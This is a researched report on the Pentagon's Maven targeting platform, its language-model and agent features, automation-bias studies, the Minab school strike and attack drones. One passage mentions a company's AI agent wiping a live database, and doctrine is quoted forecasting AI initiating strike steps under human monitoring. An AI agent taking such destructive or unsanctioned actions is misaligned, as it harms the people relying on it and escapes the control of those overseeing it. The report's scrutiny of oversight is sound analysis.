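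Next, a user proposes a detection as a target. Staff must confirm that it is a lawful target, rank it against others and assign it to a unit that can attack it. Maven carries the request from analyst to decision-maker. It also shows people different information depending on their role and security clearance. This protects secrets, but it could leave the person who approves a strike unable to open the source behind a label.

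An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces within reach that could strike a target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Once the chain of command has approved the attack, the user can order it from the same screen, watch the result and store the damage assessment. By 2024 the 18th Airborne Corps could pass a target along digitally in under a minute, according to C4ISRNet.

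A person therefore acts at several points between the yellow box appearing and the strike, and the system's designers have tried to make each action quick.

### Language models and agents

Large language models, which generate text after training on enormous amounts of it, came later than image recognition. Analysts can ask them questions in ordinary English, have them summarise uploaded documents, or request possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has supplied these capabilities so far.

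In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), Manson said Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS repeats a similar fivefold figure from her book, which attributes it to an unnamed official, so the two are probably not independent. Neither figure measures how many of those targets were correct.

A language model's mistakes are also harder to check than a recognition model's. An analyst can look at the picture to see whether a recognition model has labelled a lorry as a launcher. Checking whether a language model's summary of forty reports has left out the one that contradicts the rest means reading all forty, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

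An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as searching databases on a schedule and acting on what it finds. Palantir already offers Maven users a tool for building agents. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced a much larger effort in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Agents from Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". Stanley's office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

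According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting, with people in "supervisory roles". In its release, the Pentagon says that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and promises rigorous testing and oversight. The release does not specify who will test the agents or what error rate they must meet.

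Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported that experts disagreed about whether agents are ready for this. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, offers a mathematical objection. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, the fragment of text it handles at one time. Some problems provably require more steps than that allows, so a model that attempts them will produce an answer without doing the computation needed to solve them. This does not establish that sorting intelligence reports is one of those problems, and an agent can hand hard calculations to ordinary software.

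Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, is more impressed by agents and more worried about how people manage them. He has seen them cut weeks of analysis to an afternoon, but he also pointed to a company whose agent wiped a live database. He is concerned about agents that act confidently with no record of their steps and nobody responsible for the result. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme told Washington Technology that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and the article concludes that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Stanley testified that the Pentagon had deployed over 60,000 agents through its general AI service by May 2026. Many of these do office work such as looking up regulations, but some advise on the law of armed conflict.

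### Contracts, budget and users

Palantir's main Maven contract dates from May 2024, runs for five years and was initially worth up to $480 million. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that it would extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million but kept the end date of May 2029, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*. Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that they expected demand to surge over the following four years.

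The contract's new ceiling is $1.275 billion, which news reports often round to $1.3 billion. This is the most the Pentagon may order, and actual spending can be much lower. The Pentagon awarded the contract to Palantir as the sole source, according to the contract database HigherGov. The Army has bought Maven separately, through an earlier $99.8 million contract to extend it to the military services and through smaller orders. In January 2026, it placed one such order with Palantir, worth up to $3.2 million, on the stated grounds that only one company could provide the product.

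The name "Maven" covers two things with different budget statuses. Project Maven, the wider effort that includes the image-recognition models, moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2023 and became a program of record there, according to Palantir. Maven Smart System, the platform users see, did not yet have that status across the department. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to give it that status by the end of September, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). He also moved oversight of the platform to Stanley's office and future contracting to the Army. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the change as an instruction and did not report that it was complete.

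A separate budget line would let Congress track Maven's cost from year to year, but it would also make Palantir harder to replace. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management platform. CSIS gives no separate figure for Maven. The money is meant to help connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide that effort. The services are also building their own software alongside Maven, so the Pentagon may end up paying for several versions of the same thing, as CSIS warned in its paper on autonomy.

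Published user numbers have risen quickly, though they do not fit together perfectly.

| Date | Users | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "Tens of thousands" | Palantir's technology chief, to Congress |
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | Reports cited by CSIS |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | James Mazol, a Pentagon research official |
| May 2026 | Over 50,000 | Stanley, to Congress |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 | Mazol |

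Mazol attributed the doubling in 2026 to the Iran war. But if Stanley's figure for May was current, most of the new users joined after the 38 days in which the military struck 13,000 targets. Stanley may have been using an old round number, or commands may have signed up after seeing what the system had done. A "user" may also be someone who opens the map to track supplies. None of these totals measures how many people nominate targets or approve strikes.

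### What is known about accuracy

The public knows much more about Maven's speed than about its errors. Stanley testified, in substance, that advanced AI is "often more accurate" than an analyst working alone, but he gave no figures to support this. He reported how many targets the military had struck in Iran but not how many it had misidentified.

Older accuracy figures are less favourable. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, says the recognition software correctly identified people, vehicles and types of building about 80 per cent of the time about a week after the first combat trials. According to an account on Nordot, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven was right closer to 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. The two tests used different objects and probably very different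 images, so the drop from 80 to 60 per cent does not mean that the software got worse.

These percentages also do not show how many of a model's identifications are wrong, which a commander needs to know. A model that recognises 60 of every 100 tanks misses 40, but it may also label few or many tractors as tanks. Precision, the share of positive identifications that are correct, measures this kind of error. It can be high even when a model misses many targets, or low even when it finds nearly all of them.

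Maven has almost certainly improved since 2024, and one advantage of how it works is that soldiers can get problems fixed quickly. Soldiers told Probasco's team that when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, they noticed, went to the developers and got a better version. In a traditional programme they might have waited years. But soldiers have to notice a problem first, and this may be harder in a war than in an exercise because they may never find out what the targets really were.

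### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine is the official guidance on how the US armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision is unclassified but not public, and the latest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg News obtained the revision and described it in a report that NDTV republished.

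The doctrine's new chapter on the future envisages a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast and does not order any purchases, but staff officers use doctrine to plan and train, so it carries more weight than a forecast in a speech.

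The same document warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions that AI has influenced, but does not supply them. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting cautions that automation does not replace human thinking.

A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision came from a multi-year process and also strengthened the guidance on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The official was describing present systems and the new chapter concerns future ones, so the reply is consistent with the doctrine but does not address the concern about where the Pentagon is heading.

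Palantir likewise maintains that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, though they select from what the software has already identified.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco's study, quotes him at the start of a later report on decision-support software. Even if this is true of every strike, it remains to be shown that the people making those decisions notice when the software is wrong.

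Michael Horowitz, the former official who oversaw the 2023 revision of the autonomy directive, studied how people rely on AI advice with Lauren Kahn in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

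This matters because the platform's user base doubled in about eight months, and many of the new users may know just enough about AI to trust it too much. But the participants were ordinary adults with no military training and no real aircraft at stake, so the effect may not be the same size in an experienced targeting cell.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a decision closer to the one at issue. Across two experiments, a total of 558 participants briefly saw aerial images with symbols that marked enemies and civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could keep or change the answer, and then decided whether to fire a missile.

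When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in most cases, even though its advice was worthless. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent on their first answers to about 50 per cent on their final ones, no better than chance.

The experiment shows that a person can be completely free to refuse, make the final decision and still be a poor safeguard. It does not reproduce Maven, whose recommendations are not random and whose users can examine more evidence than one fleeting picture. A trained analyst has good reason to give some weight to software that is usually right. But Holbrook's participants at least formed an opinion before they heard the robot's answer, whereas a Maven analyst may see the yellow box first. The Pentagon might improve this safeguard by showing analysts a sample of target images without the label and comparing their answers with the software's.

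According to GZERO Media, Manson says commanders still make the final call, but she is concerned that the process leading up to it now moves so fast that they are becoming less able to cross-check. Her evidence comes from interviews rather than measurements. A simple calculation shows why she could be right even if every reviewer is conscientious.

### How many errors get through

Suppose Maven nominates 1,000 targets and 90 per cent are correct, a figure invented for illustration. The list then contains 100 errors. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of these, they approve the other 40. Assuming they reject no correct nominations, they approve 940 targets, of which about 4 per cent are wrong.

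The third column of the table shows the result if reviewers need two minutes per target to catch 60 per cent of the errors, and each further two minutes catches 60 per cent of those left. The last column shows the result under the harsher assumption that 30 of the 100 errors come from outdated records that match everything else on the screen, so reviewers can't detect them there however long they look.

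| Minutes per target | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 targets | Errors approved | Errors approved if 30 are undetectable on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 63 | 74 |
| 2 | 33 | 40 | 58 |
| 4 | 67 | 16 | 41 |
| 8 | 133 | 3 | 32 |

More review time helps a great deal at first. Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people split those targets, each target would get 72 seconds of review. Under the assumptions in the third column, the cell would approve about 58 of the 100 errors.

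The volume of targets matters even more. A team with enough staff to spend two minutes on each of 1,000 targets a day would have only 24 seconds for each if the number rose to 5,000, the increase that Manson attributes to language models. With the software's accuracy unchanged, the number of errors on the list would rise from 100 to 500, and the number the team approved would rise from 40 to about 416.

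Better software may also help less than expected because reviewers may come to trust it and catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If precision rises to 95 per cent, the original list of 1,000 contains only 50 errors, but reviewers who catch 20 per cent of them still approve 40.

A defender of the system could fairly reply that a real target passes through more than one review. If a lawyer or commander independently caught 60 per cent of the 40 errors that the first reviewer missed, only 16 would remain. But a second reviewer who reads the same label from the same old record is not independent and will tend to make the same mistake. Spending longer on each target also gives a mobile launcher more time to fire or drive away.

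More automation might work better than longer human review for the errors in the last column. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. If this check caught half of the outdated records, it would remove 15 errors that an eight-minute review would have missed. It would work because it adds new information, which another approval step might not.

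### Why Maven can avoid senior review

Maven stays outside the senior review because officials ordinarily treat it as decision support, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. Even if they counted Maven and the missile it helps to aim as a single weapon, the combination would be semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt, because an operator chooses each target. That exemption requires only that a human make the selection, so it would still apply if an analyst accepted nearly every nomination without examining it closely.

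As a result, a drone that chooses which tanks to attack within a small area needs senior review, but a platform that supplies thousands of targets to many kinds of weapon does not, even though a flaw in the platform could cause far more mistaken strikes.

Other rules still apply to Maven. Probasco notes that a 2021 Pentagon memorandum on responsible AI guides such systems, and commanders must follow the law of war on every strike. A sensible argument against sending Maven through the existing review is that it could slow repairs. Its developers have worked in 90-day cycles, and if three of the Pentagon's most senior officials had to approve each new version, soldiers might wait a long time for fixes like the one that improved the algorithm's performance in bad weather.

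In the future described in the April doctrine, whether the exemption still applies could depend on which steps AI initiates. If AI initiated a strike and a person only monitored it, the software and the weapon together would select and engage a target without further human action. Officials would have a strong argument for treating the combination as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which needs senior review unless a defensive exemption applies. If AI initiated only earlier steps, such as redirecting a satellite, adding a building to the target list and assigning an aircraft, a person could still give the final approval and the review would still not apply.

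## The school strike in Minab and AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. No other American targeting error this century has killed more children. The strike involved no autonomous weapon, since people choose a Tomahawk's destination before they launch it. But officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, had relied too heavily on Maven (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

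### The strike and its victims

The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military, on land that had once been part of the base. Commercial satellite images show walls and new entrances separating the two by about 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Yet the site was still classified as a Guard facility when planners considered it as a target. A US intelligence analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the military's main targeting database.

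The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. In the first week, Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reported that the United States was attacking naval targets in the south while Israel struck missile sites in the west.

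Counts of the dead vary. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva first said that 150 students had died, which Reuters could not confirm. Iranian officials soon claimed between 168 and 180 deaths, including teachers and parents, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Fox News also quoted Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist who distrusted the figures because they all came from the regime. Bloomberg estimated in June that the strike had killed 120 children. In September it put the total at more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

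Accounts also differ on the time between the strikes. A photograph caption in the Fox News report puts two strikes about 40 minutes apart, while a munitions expert told Reuters that images suggested the school and the base were hit at or nearly the same time. A gap of 40 minutes might have given someone a chance to notice the error and stop the second attack.

### An investigation with no published result

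Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, the officials told Bloomberg. On 13 March Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said.

In July CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). On 13 July lawmakers demanded the findings from the probe of the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The next day Trump told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

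In September, the officials said the report was nearly complete and had been for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official maintained that the investigation was still under way. Classified intelligence might justify redacting parts of the report, but it is harder to see how it would justify delaying its release until after an election.

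The Atlantic reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not given a cause, according to a Russian-language summary in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). Members of Congress also had little chance to ask questions in the region. Since 3 March, delegations had needed Hegseth's personal approval for any Pentagon help with visits there, and the department turned down requests from a Democratic and a Republican senator.

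In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, and wrote that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". It reached the same finding on a strike the same day in the town of Lamerd, which killed 22 people, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes. Her reply, as Zee News reported it, did not address whether anyone had verified the target.

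### The evidence on AI's part

Officials have confirmed on the record only details of the campaign as a whole, such as Stanley's figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours. These details do not establish that AI contributed to the error in Minab.

The more specific claims come from anonymous officials cited by Bloomberg. Many outlets have repeated these claims, but that does not corroborate them. According to the officials, the Minab site went into Maven with other potential targets, under its old classification, and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In past wars, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven helped cut much of that work to several minutes. "Recommended" could mean that an algorithm ranked the school highly or that an officer picked it from the screen.

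The Los Angeles Times reported that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours, but did not name a source for the count. NOTUS wrote that Anthropic's Claude "reportedly" helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the same period. That is roughly the day's total, so the claim may credit Claude with every strike that any part of the targeting system supported. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV confirms only that Anthropic supplied tools for use in the Iran operations. NOTUS also wrote that the school strike brought scrutiny to the military's use of models such as Claude to identify targets, but it gave no evidence that Claude was involved in that strike.

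The officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for detecting weak intelligence, and that nothing indicates its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said users of such tools often develop an understanding that differs from the contract.

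If the officials are right, this was an odd form of automation bias, because the staff trusted the absence of a warning. A screen with no warning looks the same whether the software checked a record and found no problem or never checked it. Palantir could be correct about its contract even if the people using its product believed that someone else had checked the records.

Nobody outside the investigation can say whether an image-recognition model examined the school, whether a language model summarised its file, or whether the screen displayed the age of the record. The names and number of the people who approved the target are also unknown.

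### The time available for each target

The time available to approve each target depends heavily on staffing, which Central Command has not published. Suppose, hypothetically, that one person approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping. That person would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people working in parallel over the same 24 hours would have had 50 targets each, and about 29 minutes per target.

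| Assumption | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 reviewer for 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers, all working for 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 20 reviewers in two 12-hour shifts | 14 minutes |
| The same shifts over four days of preparation | 58 minutes |
| The same four days, with 3,000 candidates for 1,000 places | 19 minutes |

The four-day cases may be closer to what happened, because planners choose many targets before a war begins. According to the officials, the administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the final days of February, which left less time to finish the list. But a target normally passes through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and the slowest stage limits how many targets can be reviewed. Giving twenty analysts an hour for each target would help little if one lawyer had to clear the whole list in a day. A realistic estimate would therefore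 need the number of qualified people at each stage, their hours, the number of targets they had already checked before February, and the number they rejected.

Someone who looked at a recent satellite image for 86 seconds might have noticed the football pitch, but would have learned nothing new from studying the outdated entry for 29 minutes.

The planners had reason to hurry because they wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Guards' navy, which can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, was high on their list. Every hour of delay would have given Iranian crews time to move launchers and fire at American forces. The case for speed is weaker for a building that had stood in the same place for years, although any officers the planners expected to find inside could have left after the first explosions.

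### Competing explanations

The officials describe small errors that added up, so several explanations could be partly true. At least some of the records needed to distinguish between them almost certainly exist, but the public has seen none of them.

| Explanation | Evidence so far | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale database | Old classification; the analyst's note in an unconnected system | Edit history of the site's entry and date of its last review |
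| Rushed human check | The late order for a huge first-day assault | Logs of who opened the file, for how long and with which images |
| Software recommendation | The site emerged from Maven as a recommended target | Maven's rankings, with Central Command's older target lists |
| Ordinary error of war | A mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021 that killed ten civilians | List of the checks that were feasible and those that staff skipped |

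The older target lists would be especially informative because they could show whether Central Command had already marked the site for attack before it adopted Maven. If it had, the software did not originate the error, though it may have carried the error forward faster. If the site first appeared after an algorithm ranked it, the software played a larger part in what happened.

Investigators could test the effect of haste by rechecking a sample of targets from the first day and another from a slower week. A much higher error rate on the first day would suggest that staff had too little time. Similar rates would suggest that the errors came from the database or from habits that did not depend on the pace.

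Of the four explanations, "ordinary error of war" fits the published evidence worst. It applies to deaths that careful people cannot prevent, such as when a family enters a building a minute before a missile arrives. The school in Minab, by contrast, had operated openly for years behind its own walls. Zand told Fox News that its pupils were children of Guards' navy personnel and that its location showed how Iran uses civilians as shields. Even if she is right about Iran's motives, they do not explain why American planners mistook the school itself for a military facility.

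### The case for better data tools

Some defenders of military AI argue that Minab shows the military had too little software. Digital evidence that the site was a school existed in at least three places: the analyst's note, commercial satellite images and the school's own website. A program that compared these with the target list could have flagged the conflict in seconds. Under the April 2026 targeting doctrine, AI would similarly compare data from several platforms to corroborate it.

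Palantir has since built a tool of this kind. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for factors that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The tool has reportedly caught some anomalies.

This argument is convincing for Minab, although connecting the analyst's note to the main database might have been enough, and that would have needed little AI. It is harder to judge whether the new tool works well in general, because nobody has published how many errors it catches or misses, or how many false alarms it raises. Staff who once wrongly assumed that Maven was checking for stale records may now trust the new check too much. Somebody must also investigate each alarm. If the tool flagged 200 of 1,000 targets on the eve of an attack, officers would need people who could find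 out what was in those 200 buildings.

### The civilian-harm programme of 2022

The Pentagon had begun to build such a staff. In August 2022 it released the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, following the Kabul strike and press investigations into other botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. Just Security counts these among the plan's causes. The plan contained 11 objectives and 133 actions, with a final deadline of September 2025. It placed specialists in the regional commands to analyse where civilians were and how an operation might affect them. It also provided for a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises the commands. Federal law requires the Pentagon to operate the centre.

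Several of the plan's measures apply directly to the kind of mistake made in Minab. One objective, on target misidentification and cognitive bias, called for "red teams", outside groups that challenge a plan, in this case by questioning whether a target is what the planners believe it to be. The Army was also developing a shared data platform to store reports of civilian harm and the lessons from them.

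The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), published its review of the programme in May. It found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. But by then at least 14 parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people. The steering committee of senior officials had also not assigned responsibility for each action until December 2024, and even then it assigned some actions only to "combatant commands", without being more specific.

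In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed to eliminate the Center or cut it sharply. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the department acted as though he had. The steering committee did not meet after December 2024, and many of the dedicated staff left or moved to other posts. The Army stopped funding the data platform, which was due to enter use in October 2025 and would have helped the Center meet three of its nine purposes under the law. The department had not fully completed any of its objectives by the deadline.

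Reports of the staff losses differ in detail but agree on their scale. Bloomberg's sources said that several teams were cut by roughly 90 per cent overall, leaving fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command went from ten people to one. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Pete Hegseth Cut the CHMR Program in 2025?* cites ProPublica figures showing a fall from just under 200 people to about two dozen overall, and from 16 to one at Central Command, which had said it needed at least nine. If that one person had spent four twelve-hour days on the first day's targets, each target would have received less than three minutes. Nine people could have spent about 26 minutes on each.

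According to the officials, no member of a civilian-harm team, including the remaining specialist, reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the group out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the site. It might well have, since the team's job included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. The inspector general's evaluation cannot settle the question because it ended in September 2025, five months before the strike.

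### The Pentagon's response

The under secretary for policy partly agreed with the inspector general but rejected the main recommendation, which called for a plan to ensure that the department complies with federal law. He argued that the department already complied because it had appointed a senior official for civilian casualties and the Center still had full-time staff. He added that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities and promised a review of it by the end of 2026. The inspector general replied that the law also requires the official to develop the policy and oversee compliance with it, and left the recommendation unresolved.

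Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told a House hearing that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm, and suggested some of the disruption came from reorganisation. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the programme "seems like it's being gutted", according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Smith also said the department was already breaking the law. The inspector general found, more cautiously, that the department "may not comply" with a policy the law requires. A former chief of harm assessments at the Center told The Intercept (2026) that this caution made the whole report a "whitewash".

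The best argument for the cuts is that software can do some of this work faster. A defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. That may prove true of finding a school on a map, but it is less plausible for investigating a strike afterwards. In May the commander of the war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no means to corroborate reported strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept pointed out that the abandoned database could have been used for this.

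Before the cuts, Hegseth asked the top commanders in 2025 about reducing the programme, and all of them wanted to keep it, according to Rose and Allam's (2026) ProPublica article, *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. Nine accepted a 65 per cent cut in staff, though, which was the mildest of the three options offered, and two refused all three. A memo from the time warned that scaling the programme back would make American strikes less efficient by increasing "target misidentification".

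By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring some of the staff, and in October Central Command held a symposium on civilian harm with technical experts and foreign allies. More staff would reduce the risk of another strike like the one in Minab only if commanders let them see the target list before an attack.

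## Attack drones and the planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On the day Tomahawks hit the school in Minab, the US military used low-cost one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, according to a Central Command statement that Task & Purpose quoted. The Pentagon now wants hundreds of thousands of attack drones and software that lets one person direct many at once. How much control that person keeps after launch depends on how the drone steers and whether the enemy can jam its radio.

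### How control changes in flight

Remotely piloted drones, such as the small "first-person-view" drones common in Ukraine, send video to a pilot who steers them by radio. The pilot picks the target, follows it if it moves, and can turn the drone away at the last second if a child comes into view. Jamming disrupts the radio signal with noise. Jamming works best near the end of a flight, when the drone is far from its pilot and close to the enemy's transmitter. A drone that loses its link may hover, turn back or crash, depending on its settings, and nobody controls where it comes down.

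A drone that navigates by waypoints doesn't need a link to an operator. Before launch, staff load a list of coordinates, and an autopilot follows them using satellite signals and motion sensors. An enemy can still push the drone off course by jamming or faking the satellite signals. Operators can recall the drone only if it carries a working radio, which a designer may leave out to save money. The drone attacks the programmed location regardless of what is there when it arrives.

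With terminal guidance, the operator marks an object in the video, and software finds the same object in each new frame and steers the drone towards it. If jamming cuts the link, the software finishes the attack, as it already could on older versions of the Switchblade 600, but the operator can then no longer call the drone off. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and two kilometres in 72 seconds, which is long enough for a bus to pull up beside the marked truck. Engineers could program the drone to break off whenever it loses the link, but then an enemy could defeat every attack with a jammer.

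The software may also lose the truck behind smoke and start tracking a similar one on the other side. The Pentagon's directive would still classify the drone as semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the original target.

In a swarm, one operator sets a task, such as destroying the rocket launchers in a valley, and software divides the searching and attacking among many drones. The operator can call off the whole swarm with one command if it reaches every drone. Stopping a single bad attack is much harder. If fifty drones choose their targets within two minutes, a supervisor has an average of 2.4 seconds to check each choice. Drones that relay messages to one another give a recall order more routes around jamming, but they can also pass on mistakes. If one drone labels a tractor as a launcher and shares the label, several others may join the attack.

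| Mode | What a person chooses | What the operator can stop | After jamming cuts the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | The target, up to impact | The attack, until the last moment | The drone probably misses or crashes |
| Waypoint navigation | A place, before launch | The attack, if the drone has a radio | It flies on to the coordinates |
| Terminal guidance | One object in the video | The attack, while the link lasts | It completes the attack |
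| Swarm | A task, and perhaps an area | The swarm as a whole, while the link lasts | It may continue, depending on its orders |

A single flight can combine several of these. A drone might follow waypoints to a village, where an operator chooses a vehicle, and then attack it under terminal guidance. The term "remotely piloted" would then describe only the middle of the flight.

More autonomy can sometimes make a drone less dangerous to civilians. A piloted drone that loses its link over a town may fall on anyone, while one with terminal guidance keeps heading for the vehicle that a person chose. This argument holds for the last few seconds of a flight but is weaker for a swarm searching a valley, because no person has chosen a vehicle.

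### What the Pentagon has and what it plans

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, an initiative to field several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles within 24 months to keep pace with China. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that its funding was uncertain and its details vague. According to DroneXL (2026), Replicator missed its August 2025 target and reportedly delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands. The exact number is classified.

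The best-documented of the new American attack drones is LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System. American engineers took apart captured Iranian Shahed-136 drones to learn how to defend against them, and the Arizona company SpektreWorks used that work to build a target drone with less range and payload than the Shahed. SpektreWorks then revealed an armed version, as described in Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Uses Shahed-Class Strike Drone in First Combat Deployment*. Each LUCAS costs around $35,000, according to Defense News (2026).

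Central Command announced the deployment of its first squadron of these drones, Task Force Scorpion Strike, on 3 December 2025. The squadron reportedly has only about two dozen people. Later that month the crew of the USS Santa Barbara launched one of the drones in the Arabian Gulf, the first launch from a naval vessel, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea*. On 28 February 2026 the squadron launched LUCAS drones from the ground against Iran, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat*. Central Command did not say in its statement that day how many drones were used or what they hit.

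Published descriptions of LUCAS's autonomy are vague. Small Wars Journal's *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025) calls the drones "largely autonomous", while Defence Industry Europe's *Historic first* describes the Shahed family as relatively simple aircraft that follow a pre-programmed path. Both can be true, because a drone that follows waypoints flies itself to a destination a person has chosen. On these descriptions, LUCAS resembles a slow, cheap cruise missile more than a weapon that searches for targets.

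Drone Dominance, the largest purchase by number, covers much smaller aircraft. In December 2025 the Army announced that $1 billion would pay for approximately 340,000 small drones for combat units over two years, or about $2,900 each. It expected to receive tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). *$55 Billion for Autonomous Warfare* (Raheja) gives a different target of over 200,000 by 2027. In October 2026 Hegseth spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems "this year" and millions later. He may have meant fiscal year 2027, which had just begun, since the Army had expected only tens of thousands in calendar 2026. These figures are all targets rather than counts of drones delivered.

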